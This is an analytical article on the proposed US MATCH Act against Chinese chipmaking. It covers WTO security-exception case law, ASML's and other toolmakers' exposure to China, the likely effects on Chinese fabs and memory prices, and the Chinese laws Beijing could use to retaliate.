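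Chinese state media have reported these remarks enthusiastically, but the Europeans agree with only part of China's case. They object strongly on jurisdiction, and Sjoerdsma's remark about AI chips also objects on proportion. None of them called American security concerns a pretext. Sjoerdsma said the cabinet opposes measures that undermine Dutch sovereignty "particularly in matters relating to our national security", which is an argument about who decides. If the Dutch government chose to adopt the same controls itself, it would satisfy that objection, and China would be no better off.

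Šefčovič's claim about leakage and the select committee's evidence can both be true. If he meant that exporters obey the European rules, he did not answer the American complaint, which is largely that those rules allow too much. The Europeans also have commercial reasons for preferring their own rules. Hu says that ASML accounts for 2.2% of Dutch economic output and expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, down from nearly a third in 2025.

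The bill includes a diplomatic phase that its sponsors can point to, but the allies would be negotiating over how to comply, because Washington would act anyway if the talks failed. Šefčovič's distinction between agreeing and imposing applies even if officials never use that fallback.

### What trade law allows

Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, requires each member to give every other member the best treatment it gives anyone. Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on exports, including licensing systems that have the same effect. A rule that singles out China and under which licenses are normally refused seems to break both. Jaffe agrees that it appears to, based on the treaty's text, but he finds almost no case law applying Article I to export controls.

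The United States defends itself under Article XXI, the security exception. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of these groups:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly".
- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

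The legal dispute is about how much discretion the words "it considers" give the member. A version of the overstretching charge came up as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences. Washington defended the licences as limits on goods that added to military potential. Czechoslovakia replied that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". It lost by 17 votes to 1, and the other members did not examine whether the licences broke Article I.

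A WTO panel, the equivalent of a trial court, first ruled on the exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, though not a party, largely agreed. China urged "extreme caution" but said the panel could review the case.

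The panel found that a state can decide what its essential interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith, but that a panel decides whether one of the listed circumstances exists. The exception is therefore "not totally 'self-judging'", according to a passage quoted in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

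A year later, a panel ruled on Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating a Qatari network's programmes. The panel required a measure to be at least plausible as a way of protecting the security interest the state invokes, and found that the refusal failed this test.

In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against the United States in a case China had brought over extra American duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. Washington had justified the duties on security grounds. The panel's report, WTO (2022), concludes that the United States had not imposed them in time of war or emergency, so the security exception did not apply. Kobayashi, in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, explains that the panel required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. Panels reached the same result in cases brought by Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

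The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because Washington blocks the appointment of its members. Washington blocked appointments for the 95th time in February 2026, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. A losing party can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

#### China's complaint about chips

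China filed its chip complaint on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel ruling. The United States agreed to talks but maintained that national security was a political matter that the WTO could not review. The Office of the US Trade Representative repeated this position even in a letter about Taiwan's request to join the talks. China expanded its complaint twice in 2023 and again in January 2025, after a new round of American controls.

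WTO rules let a complainant ask for a panel if talks have not settled a dispute within 60 days. More than three years later, when Jaffe's article came out in April 2026, the case had still not gone to a panel. China has not explained the delay, but there are two likely reasons. The United States could appeal any defeat and leave the dispute unresolved, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would also apply to China's own export controls.

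Jaffe considers the merits a close call. The United States would find it hard to show an emergency, because panels have required something close to a breakdown in relations and it kept trading with China throughout. It would have a stronger argument under the part of the exception that covers military supply. One panel has suggested that this part needs a less searching test, and the Chinese military's purchases of commercial Nvidia chips would support that argument.

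The MATCH Act would probably be somewhat harder to defend on that ground than a ban on finished chips, because a lithography machine goes to a fab, and only the chips made there might reach the army. The word "indirectly" may well be broad enough to cover the machine when the fab makes advanced processors, but it is hard to apply to a tool that can make only ordinary ones.

Even if China won a WTO case, the ruling would not settle its complaint that US controls are disproportionate. WTO panels have examined whether a security measure is plausible and made in good faith, but not whether a milder one would be enough, so a clumsy and excessive control could pass.

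#### The American view that each state judges for itself

The United States rejects even that limited review. In a footnote to a paper on reforming the organisation, USTR (2025) calls a country's security interests, and the action needed to protect them, "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". The footnote answers members who had compared the American position with the freedom of China and others to call themselves developing countries. USTR replied that development, unlike security, can be measured.

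In March 2026, the United States asked WTO members to adopt its reading of the security exception as authoritative. Under that reading, a panel would only note that a state had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with a US paper of December 2024. The earlier proposal pointed injured countries to a "non-violation" claim, through which they could seek a rebalancing of trade concessions without a ruling that any rules had been broken. The March proposal's security passage does not mention non-violation claims.

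The American position that only the state itself can judge its security needs has some merit. No government will drop a measure it thinks vital to its safety because a WTO panel disagrees, and repeatedly ignored rulings would weaken the WTO. But if only the state can judge, then legally no government can ever overstretch national security, and the United States would have no legal argument against Chinese measures that invoke it.

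### China's own definition and its rare earth rules

China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the relative absence of danger to the state's major interests. Those interests include sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, and sustainable economic and social development. Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security extends to culture, technology and food, among other areas. An American government using the same definition could easily justify the MATCH Act, since losing a lead in AI would count as a danger to economic development.

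The rare earth rules of October 2025 make it hard for Chinese officials to argue that China's broad definition of national security at home does not restrict anyone else's trade. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking tools, and China dominates their processing. Under the rules, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. The rules also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology, on the same principle as the American foreign direct product rule. Officials were to decide case by case on licence applications connected with chips of 14 nanometres or finer and the equipment to make them.

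China suspended the rules for a year in November 2025 under the trade truce, before the provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect. It may have intended them mainly as leverage against similar American measures. Even so, China cannot claim authority over a Dutch machine because it contains a trace of Chinese metal and also argue that such claims are wrong in principle. The 0.1% threshold is far below the 25% that the United States usually applies to American content, though the MATCH Act would set an even lower one.

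China still uses controls of this kind. The restrictions on seven European organisations that MOFCOM (2026) announced on 24 April also apply to people outside China. They are narrower than the rare earth rules because the goods themselves come from China, and many countries control re-exports in the same way.

The ministry has also mixed national security with other motives, much as it accuses Washington of doing. In June, after restricting exports to ten American organisations, MOFCOM (2026) said it had acted both to safeguard national security and in response to the American list of "Chinese military companies". If American talk of AI leadership is evidence of a pretext, the ministry's open reference to retaliation is evidence at least as strong.

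China's complaint can be hypocritical and still correct, so none of this excuses the United States. But it does undermine the April statement's claim that China "consistently opposes any practice" of overstretching national security. Beijing's April 2026 regulations on foreign jurisdiction are more carefully framed. According to People's Daily Online, they allow countermeasures against "unlawful" extraterritorial jurisdiction, which leaves China free to regard its own as lawful.

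## The warning about global chip supply chains

On 25 April the Commerce Ministry warned that the bills would disrupt the semiconductor industry's "industrial and supply chains", but it gave no figures and did not explain how. The MATCH Act could cause such disruption in several ways. Foreign toolmakers would lose sales in China. Chinese plants that lost servicing would gradually produce fewer working chips, and buyers elsewhere might then run short of memory and older kinds of chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, might have trouble running their plants in China. Beijing could add to the disruption by retaliating, but the ministry was warning about the effects of the bills themselves.

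### How much ASML sells in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue range from 27% to "around half", largely because people mix up two measures. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, customers in China accounted for 29.1% of total net sales in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* and much other coverage give 33%, which is China's share of system sales (machines only), as the breakdown from the market research firm TrendForce shows.

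The 27% comes from *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis of the bill by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That figure matches neither annual measure and may be for a single quarter. The "around half" in Pascoe (2026), *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, is wrong.

ASML's dependence on China was already shrinking without any action by Congress. The company expects China to bring in about 20% of total sales in 2026, down from 29.1%. Reports that start from 33% make the fall look somewhat steeper than it is. ASML has forecast too low before. In July 2025 it expected about 25% for that year, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026). But in October 2026, with three quarters of the year over, it still expected about 20%, so the 2026 forecast is probably close.

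#### Working out the part at risk

ASML sold €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Machines brought in €24.5 billion, and servicing and "field options" (upgrades to machines customers already have) brought in the other €8.2 billion. Together with the two percentages for China, these totals give a rough picture of ASML's business there.

| ASML in 2025 | Calculation | € billion |
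|---|---|---|
| All sales to China | 29.1% of 32.7 | 9.5 |
| Machines sold to China | 33% of 24.5 | 8.1 |
| Servicing and upgrades in China | 9.5 minus 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Immersion machines sold to China | between the limits below | 5.6 to 8.1 |

ASML does not publish the last figure, but its worldwide sales limit what it could be. Immersion machines made up 42% of system sales and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines 48%, according to *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026). That leaves about 10%, or €2.4 billion, for older lithography machines and measuring tools. China cannot buy EUV machines, so even if it had bought all the older machines and measuring tools, it would still have spent about €5.6 billion on immersion machines.

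ASML's sales of immersion machines and servicing in China were therefore worth between €7.1 billion and €9.5 billion in 2025, or 22% to 29% of its total sales. With China's share of sales down to 20% and the same mix of products, the range for 2026 would be about 15% to 20%. The loss would be somewhat smaller, since some of these sales probably go to foreign-owned plants in China, which the committee's version of the bill would exempt.

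### What the toolmakers would lose

Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on immersion machines and services for China would cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue and 16–17% of its operating profit, before counting any extra sales elsewhere, according to *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. Profit would fall further than revenue because servicing earns high margins. The revenue estimate is at the low end of the range above. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives the same percentages but attributes them to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, probably by mistake.

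If the estimate is applied to ASML's 2025 results, its profit of €11.3 billion would fall by nearly €1.9 billion. That €11.3 billion was calculated after deducting the €4.7 billion ASML spent on research that year. The company would still have plenty of money to develop new machines, which matters more to the rest of the chip industry than ASML's dividends do.

JPMorgan's estimate is lower. Its analysts wrote in late November that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10%, and Pascoe adds that earnings per share could drop by about 12%. In the worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China. Losing only half seems plausible because the bill restricts servicing only at listed plants. Chinese demand for other equipment could also fall by a third, but reports disagree about which equipment. Pascoe refers to "less advanced equipment",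 while Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026), a Dutch report on the same research, refers to advanced equipment.

The largest figure in circulation for ASML's Chinese sales at risk is $9 billion, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives as an upper limit. The article contrasts it with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually cite. At the exchange rate in Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, where €32.7 billion equals $39 billion, $9 billion is about €7.5 billion. ASML's annual report forecasts total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026. China's expected share, a fifth, would be €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, so the $9 billion is roughly everything ASML expects to sell there in a year.

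Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, seems to have had a similar outcome in mind when he told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The bill might allow that but would not require it. China makes very few lithography machines of any kind, so American officials could put ASML's older machines on the chokepoint list as well as the immersion ones. How close the loss came to $9 billion would depend largely on which machines they listed.

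ASML could probably absorb even the larger loss. It can make at least 80 EUV machines in 2027, has nearly sold out of them, and wants to make 30% more in 2028, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. In 2025 it sold 48, at an average of roughly €245 million each. At that price, selling 32 more in 2027 would bring in about €7.8 billion, as much as its whole Chinese business. Most of those sales would happen with or without the bill, so they would not make up for what ASML lost in China, but the company would still be growing.

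Investors appear to agree. JPMorgan kept its "overweight", or buy, rating, and ASML's shares rose 3% on the day of the bank's estimate, according to 中财网's *摩根大通警示：Match Act或致ASML2028营收降10%* (2026). But the shares had fallen by about a third since June, so investors may already have accounted for the bill.

Lam Research has depended on China more than ASML has. China accounted for $2.28 billion, or 43%, of Lam's revenue in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, The Next Web reported in April, and the company expected the share to fall below 30% during 2026. Applied Materials expected to lose between $600 million and $710 million in Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year. The MATCH Act was not law, so this expected loss probably reflects earlier American rules.

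The bill might cost these two companies less than it would cost ASML, because many of their etching and deposition tools have good Chinese rivals and so may not count as chokepoints. Their sales to listed plants would still be at risk.

### What would happen to Chinese plants without servicing

Ending servicing would damage a chip plant slowly. A lithography machine has to align each pattern with the layer beneath to within a few nanometres, and engineers correct it as its parts wear and drift. Without those corrections, alignment slips and fewer of the chips on each silicon wafer work. Chips that need multi-patterning would suffer first, because several exposures have to line up within a single layer. Older chips have wider lines and tolerate larger errors, so a plant without servicing could probably keep making them well after its advanced chips had become too expensive to produce.

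IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without servicing. Experts cited by ChinaTalk thought the tools might stop working within a year. Both estimates are informed guesses, since no government has ever cut off servicing for so many lithography machines. Chinese fabs are thought to run more than 300 DUV machines, according to IO+'s October article. That figure probably includes only immersion machines, because ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds worldwide in 2024 alone and China was its largest market.

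China has some experience running chip plants without full support. American toolmakers already cannot service its advanced fabs, yet SMIC makes 7-nanometre processors for Huawei and was trying to double its capacity for them in 2026, according to The Next Web. But SMIC still had support from Dutch and Japanese engineers. Losing ASML's help would be much harder to manage, because ASML has no Chinese alternative in lithography.

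Even on the faster estimates, the effects would take a long time to reach the market. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, it would apply to foreign toolmakers from about late August 2027, or late October with the extension. On IO+'s estimate of a further 12 to 18 months, yields would start to fall between late summer 2028 and spring 2029, or later at plants with good stocks of spare parts.

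The bill's supporters would see falling yields at SMIC's advanced lines as the bill working as intended. Huawei and China's AI developers would bear most of that loss, because SMIC makes its most advanced processors mainly for Chinese companies, so it gives little support to the ministry's warning about *global* supply chains. Those companies might then try to buy more chips from abroad, which would raise prices a little for everyone, but only if Washington and Beijing both allowed the sales.

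SMIC's plants would be on the list whatever they make, including lines that produce older chips used in ordinary electronics around the world. Those lines could also lose servicing. This harm is not the bill's aim, and Congress could avoid most of it by listing production lines according to what they make.

### The memory shortage

CSIS considers memory chips the most immediate commercial risk. Of the two main kinds, CXMT makes DRAM, which temporarily holds the data a processor is working on, and YMTC makes NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. According to CSIS, memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and data centres were on course to take 70% of the year's supply. It argues that an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would reduce the two firms' output and raise prices further, which would hurt consumer electronics makers and American and European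 plans for AI.

How far prices rose would depend on how much memory the two companies make. In 2025 CXMT probably had about 5% of the world DRAM market and YMTC around 10% of the NAND market, though the figures vary depending on whether one counts revenue or volume. Both companies have been expanding, so their shares are probably higher now. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American firm Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

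When supplies are tight, losing output from a producer with a small market share can still have a sizable effect on prices. Suppose CXMT makes 5% of the world's DRAM and loses 40% of its output. World supply would fall by 2%. If buyers, who have no real substitute for memory, cut their purchases by only 2% when the price rises by 10%, the price would have to rise by about 10% to bring demand back in line with supply. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest an increase that buyers would notice, though far smaller than the one they faced in early 2026.

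Timing is a problem for CSIS's argument. The MATCH Act cannot have made the shortage worse in 2026, and its effects on yields would probably not appear until late 2028. The ban on sales would take even longer to have an effect because, according to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. The argument therefore depends on CSIS's other claim, that the shortage will last well into the 2030s. That may be right, but forecasts that far ahead are unreliable in the memory business, which has a long history of shortages followed by gluts.

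The delay between a new law and its effects would also give other suppliers time to respond. In its 2025 accounts, ASML reported that DRAM makers were expanding faster to meet AI demand, and it expected much higher sales to memory customers in 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would know roughly when Chinese output might start to fall. They might not replace all of it, because new fabs take years to build and AI companies have already claimed much of the new capacity, but no one would face the abrupt loss that CSIS describes.

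The link to AI is also less direct than CSIS implies. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked so that data can move to and from the processor very quickly. CXMT had hoped to mass-produce a version of it in 2026, but by April that looked unlikely, according to The Next Web. American data centres would therefore not lose a supplier they now rely on, but they would be harmed indirectly. If CXMT made less ordinary DRAM, the price of ordinary DRAM would rise, and Samsung or Micron would have more reason to make it instead of high-bandwidth memory.

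YMTC is a weaker example than CXMT. Modern flash memory gets its capacity from stacking many layers, and the hardest step is etching deep holes through the stack. Cutting off ASML would hurt YMTC less than cutting off Tokyo Electron's etching tools, and China has its own etching tools.

### Older chips and the Korean plants

China exported $256.75 billion worth of chips in the first eight months of 2026, 103.9% more than a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The average price per chip rose by 95.8%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4% (2.039 / 1.958 ≈ 1.04). Nearly all of the growth in value came from higher prices or more expensive kinds of chips, which is consistent with a memory shortage.

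These exports show that foreign buyers would notice a serious fall in Chinese production, but they do not show that the bill would cause one. Existing machines would keep running, and plants that are not on the list would keep their servicing. The bill would affect those plants mainly through its countrywide limits on new immersion machines, which would slow their expansion. Carmakers and appliance makers would see slower growth in chip supply and less downward pressure on prices before they saw any shortages. Losing low-priced chips can still be costly, as carmakers learned in 2025 when they lost supplies from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, but that interruption was sudden and this one would be gradual.

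Some of the exports also come from foreign-owned plants. Samsung and SK Hynix make large amounts of memory in China, and The Next Web pointed out in April that their plants there depend on servicing from the companies the bill would restrict. The committee's exemption for existing foreign-owned plants largely removes the risk of losing that servicing.

Samsung and SK Hynix would still have reasons to worry. According to CSIS, they import foreign DUV machines under waivers that last only a year, so they have to plan plants that will run for decades without knowing whether the waivers will be renewed. New plants might not qualify for the exemption. If ASML and Tokyo Electron lost much of their other business in China, they might also keep fewer engineers and spare parts there, which would make servicing slower and more expensive for the Koreans. But Samsung and SK Hynix compete with CXMT and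 YMTC and would profit from higher memory prices, so they probably have more to gain from the bill than any other companies in China.

### Would a cutoff speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML and the Dutch government argue that the bill would help China's own toolmakers. Dassen said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their tools faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that he also called the technology in question eleven years old and warned that the bill could lead the Chinese to copy Western technology illegally sooner. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

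A new lithography machine gets better mainly through use. Its maker needs a fab that will run it, put up with breakdowns and report what went wrong. As long as SMIC can buy a reliable machine from ASML, it has little reason to give up production time to run a Chinese prototype. If ASML's machines were no longer for sale, even a poor Chinese machine would have many customers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang.

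But China produces only about 1% of the lithography equipment it needs, according to CSIS. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Zhang that domestic lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. He may be right about the simpler machines, though his role gives him a reason to be optimistic. So small an industry seems unlikely to replace ASML's immersion machines by 2028.

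Copying an ASML machine is harder than taking one apart. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, makes all its lenses and mirrors. ASML warns investors that if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". A Chinese firm would have to reproduce the lenses, the rest of the machine, and the skills of the people who make both. Losing ASML's support would give Chinese fabs less reason to keep their immersion machines intact, but they would have nothing new to copy because they have had these machines for years and could have dismantled one at any time.

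Earlier controls have a mixed record. China has been without access to ASML's EUV machines for seven years, which has given it a strong incentive to build its own, but it has none in ordinary commercial use. Chinese etching and deposition tools have done much better under American controls, but they were easier to make, and heavy state support makes it hard to tell how much the controls contributed. EUV is the closer comparison for lithography, although immersion machines are considerably simpler and China should be able to master them sooner.

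Beijing was already pushing for domestic chipmaking equipment before the MATCH Act was introduced. It had told chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment at home, and its current five-year plan includes a fully domestic set of tools for making 7-nanometre chips, according to The Next Web. The bill could add customers and urgency to that existing effort. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out, as IO+ reported in October. If he is right, ASML would lose the Chinese market with or without the bill, which would affect only the timing.

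"Inevitably" is too strong, because ASML could keep selling in China for a long time if its machines stayed clearly better than the local ones. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), a policy staffer at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, published an article in June on why the country's chip industry views the bill as a major threat. Chinese toolmakers might welcome the bill for the extra business, but the chipmakers who would have to use their machines have good reason not to.

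Dassen and the bill's sponsors could both be right, because a cutoff could speed up Chinese toolmaking and still hold back Chinese chipmaking for years. Suppose, using invented dates, that China would have good immersion machines of its own by 2034 without the bill and by 2031 with it. With the bill, China would go about four years without new immersion machines, from 2027 to 2031, but become independent of ASML three years earlier. The real dates could easily be further apart or closer together. An American who expects the next few years to decide the contest over AI might accept that trade-off. The Dutch would find it much less attractive, since they would lose the sales immediately and their influence over China's chip industry three years early.

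## The laws that would let Beijing retaliate

The Commerce Ministry cited no law when it promised "necessary measures", but since 2020 China has adopted a series of laws and rules for answering foreign sanctions and export controls. Several of them let officials punish a foreign company for obeying another government, as the MATCH Act would require ASML to do.

The newest measures are two sets of regulations from April 2026 by the State Council, China's cabinet. Order No. 834 covers industrial and supply chain security, and Order No. 835 covers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. State Council regulations outrank ministry rules but not laws passed by the national legislature.

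Beijing had begun adopting both orders before Representative Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April, so neither was a reply to the committee vote. Premier Li Qiang signed Order 834 on 31 March and the government published it on 7 April, according to *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (Yu, Jiang and Jia, 2026). The cabinet approved Order 835 on 27 March, Li signed it on 7 April, and it was published on 13 April, according to *『中国反外国不当域外管轄条例』の公布・施行* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls.

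Chinese commentators gave other reasons for the timing. 玉渊谭天's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益* (2026), from a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, cited American threats to sanction Chinese banks that handled Iranian oil money.

### Order No. 834: supply chain security

Most of Order 834 is about China's own preparations, such as stockpiles, early warnings and emergency production. The powers to retaliate are in Articles 14 to 16.

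Article 14 applies when a foreign state breaks international law by placing discriminatory restrictions on China's supply chains. China may then limit trade with that state, charge special fees and put those responsible on a countermeasures list. Article 15 covers companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese customers in violation of "normal market transaction principles". They can lose the right to trade with China, invest there or do business with Chinese firms. Article 16 requires everyone in China to carry out these measures.

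The April text left the details to "relevant departments". On 22 June the Commerce Ministry took charge of investigations through its *商务部公告2026年第24号 公布《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》* (2026). Any Chinese company can now send the ministry evidence that a foreign measure has harmed or may harm the country's supply chain security. If the ministry opens a case, it can question the foreign company, copy documents, hold hearings and inspect sites, including those abroad if the government there doesn't object. If the company withholds information, the ministry can rule based on the evidence it has. It then publishes a finding and chooses penalties with other departments.

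The ministry can also drop a case once the foreign side changes its conduct or agrees to a settlement. The rules set no deadline, so the ministry could keep a company under investigation for as long as it found that useful.

The June rules seem to require substantial harm to supply chain security, or a threat of it, in every case, because they describe all the forbidden conduct in one sentence that ends with that condition. The ministry can meet this requirement fairly easily, since it judges the harm itself and may count effects on the industry's competitiveness and "development potential". In April, Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) read Article 15 more broadly, as allowing an investigation either for discrimination against a Chinese customer or for damage to China's supply chains. On that reading, a company could face penalties for dropping a single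 customer even if the effect on the industry was negligible.

GvW's *State Council Order No. 834* (2026) finds that the penalties largely overlap with existing powers and that the main change is the broader range of conduct that can trigger them.

### Order No. 835: extraterritorial jurisdiction

Order 835 applies when a foreign state claims authority over conduct that China thinks the state has no right to regulate. The Justice Ministry leads the assessment and considers whether the foreign measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies. It may also consider "other relevant factors".

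If the ministry finds a measure unlawful, it may announce the finding, and nobody may then carry out the measure or help others do so. The ban applies to parties inside and outside China, according to Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*. A Chinese company that cannot avoid complying with the foreign measure may ask the Justice Ministry for permission.

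The order also created two ways to pressure particular companies. The Justice Ministry can issue a prohibition order, which tells a named company to stop complying with the foreign measure. Government departments can put foreign companies and individuals on a "malicious entity list" if they promoted the measure or took part in it. Officials can then freeze their assets, fine them, refuse them visas, and cut off their trade, investment and access to Chinese data. These penalties can extend to any organisation that a listed party controls or helps run.

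Debevoise thinks the word "promote", which does not appear in China's earlier anti-sanctions law, covers lobbying. On that reading, an American toolmaker that lobbied Congress for tighter limits on its Dutch rivals could be put on the list even if it had never cut off a Chinese customer.

English readers can easily confuse this list with an older one. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* calls it the "List of Unreliable Entities", the name of a separate blacklist the Commerce Ministry has run since 2020.

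Article 19 makes it uncertain how far Order 835 would apply to the MATCH Act. Other Chinese rules take precedence where they have different provisions on export controls, or on foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The MATCH Act arguably fits both descriptions. Debevoise thinks the other rules would prevail, but CMS's *State Council Decree 835* says they may apply alongside the order. If Debevoise is right, the Commerce Ministry would probably take over the lead from the Justice Ministry.

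### The older powers

| Power | Who decides | What triggers it | Whom it can reach | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law (2020) and dual-use regulations (2024) | Commerce Ministry | Risks to national security, misuse of goods, or another state's abuse of export controls | Chinese exporters, foreign buyers and some foreign resellers | Refuse licences, ban sales to listed buyers |
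| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Several departments, through an office in the Commerce Ministry | A foreign company endangers China's interests or cuts off Chinese customers | Foreign companies and individuals | Ban trade and investment, refuse entry, impose fines |
| Blocking rules (2021) | Several departments, led by the Commerce Ministry | A foreign law stops Chinese parties from dealing with third countries | Mainly people and companies in China, including foreign-owned ones | Forbid compliance, fine those who disobey |
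| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) and its implementing rules (2025) | State Council departments | Foreign states try to contain China, or others help to harm its interests | Those responsible, their families, managers and affiliates | Freeze assets, refuse visas, ban dealings |
| Anti-Monopoly Law (amended 2022) | State Administration for Market Regulation | Abuse of a dominant position, or a merger that harms competition | Any company whose conduct affects competition in China | Impose fines, block mergers |
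| Cybersecurity review | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | A network product may endanger national security | Suppliers to critical infrastructure | Stop operators from buying the product |

Most of the other powers threaten a foreign company's access to the Chinese market, but the Export Control Law can cut off its supply of Chinese materials wherever it operates. Article 48 allows China to act reciprocally against any state that abuses export controls and harms China's security or interests, and Beijing could easily apply that description to the MATCH Act.

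The ministry can also put a foreign buyer on its control list, as it did with the seven European organisations in April. The 2024 regulations let it extend controls to goods made abroad with specified Chinese materials or technology. None of this requires a complaint from a Chinese company or a long investigation, so the ministry can act in a day.

The unreliable entity list works more like Article 15 of Order 834. The Commerce Ministry's Order No. 4 of 2020 allows listing when a foreign company breaks off normal dealings with a Chinese company, or discriminates against it, and seriously harms its lawful rights. Officials need to show harm to only one customer, not damage to a supply chain. They can open a case on their own initiative or after a tip-off. They first put companies on the list in February 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial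 Jurisdiction* (2026).

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is the only one of China's special anti-sanctions instruments that the legislature passed. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue. It applies without prior announcement from a ministry. Decisions to impose countermeasures under the law are final, so a company cannot challenge them in court. The 2025 implementing rules let officials seize or freeze many kinds of property, including bank deposits, shares, patents and other intellectual property, and money that customers owe.

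The blocking rules are narrower. They cover foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from doing business with a third country, such as an American law that stops a Chinese factory from buying from a Dutch supplier. According to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*, the Commerce Ministry had the power for more than five years to forbid compliance with such laws before it issued its first blocking order, the May announcement about five oil refiners.

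A blocking order is weaker than a prohibition order under Order 835. CMS explains that a blocking order tells the public not to comply with a foreign law, and anyone who disobeys faces a warning, an order to correct the conduct or a fine. A prohibition order names a company, which can lose its rights to trade and transfer data if it disobeys.

Antitrust and cybersecurity reviews have ordinary purposes, but officials can time them to coincide with a trade dispute. Large international mergers often need Chinese approval if the companies have enough sales in China. In a cybersecurity review, officials consider the risk that politics or trade disputes will interrupt supply. An American chip company under growing export controls would struggle to pass that test. Toolmakers are less exposed to cybersecurity reviews, which mainly cover network products for critical infrastructure, because a lithography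 machine doesn't fit that category well.

Article 41 of the Foreign Trade Law gives the Commerce Ministry another general power, to investigate whether trade affects national security. The ministry opened its first such investigation in August 2026, into printers and copiers with foreign software, Yicai reported. Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026) adds that the ministry will examine China's reliance on foreign suppliers and the effects of foreign government policies. The ministry has 12 months to finish, and can extend that deadline. It could investigate American chipmaking tools on the same grounds, though China would find those much harder to replace than office equipment.

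### If ASML stopped servicing a machine

Suppose the MATCH Act is in force, the 240 days have passed and the Netherlands has not matched the American rules. ASML has a contract to maintain an immersion machine at an SMIC plant in Shanghai that is on the American list. The US Commerce Department refuses ASML a licence to continue, so ASML stops the work.

#### Which Chinese laws ASML might break

ASML would be most clearly exposed under Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. SMIC would argue that the American rule discriminates against Chinese companies and that ASML is carrying it out. That argument would be strong because the rule applies to plants in China and other countries of concern, and the bill names SMIC. ASML could reply that the restriction is an export control and not a sanction, but the Chinese law covers "discriminatory restrictive measures", a term that seems broad enough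 to include both.

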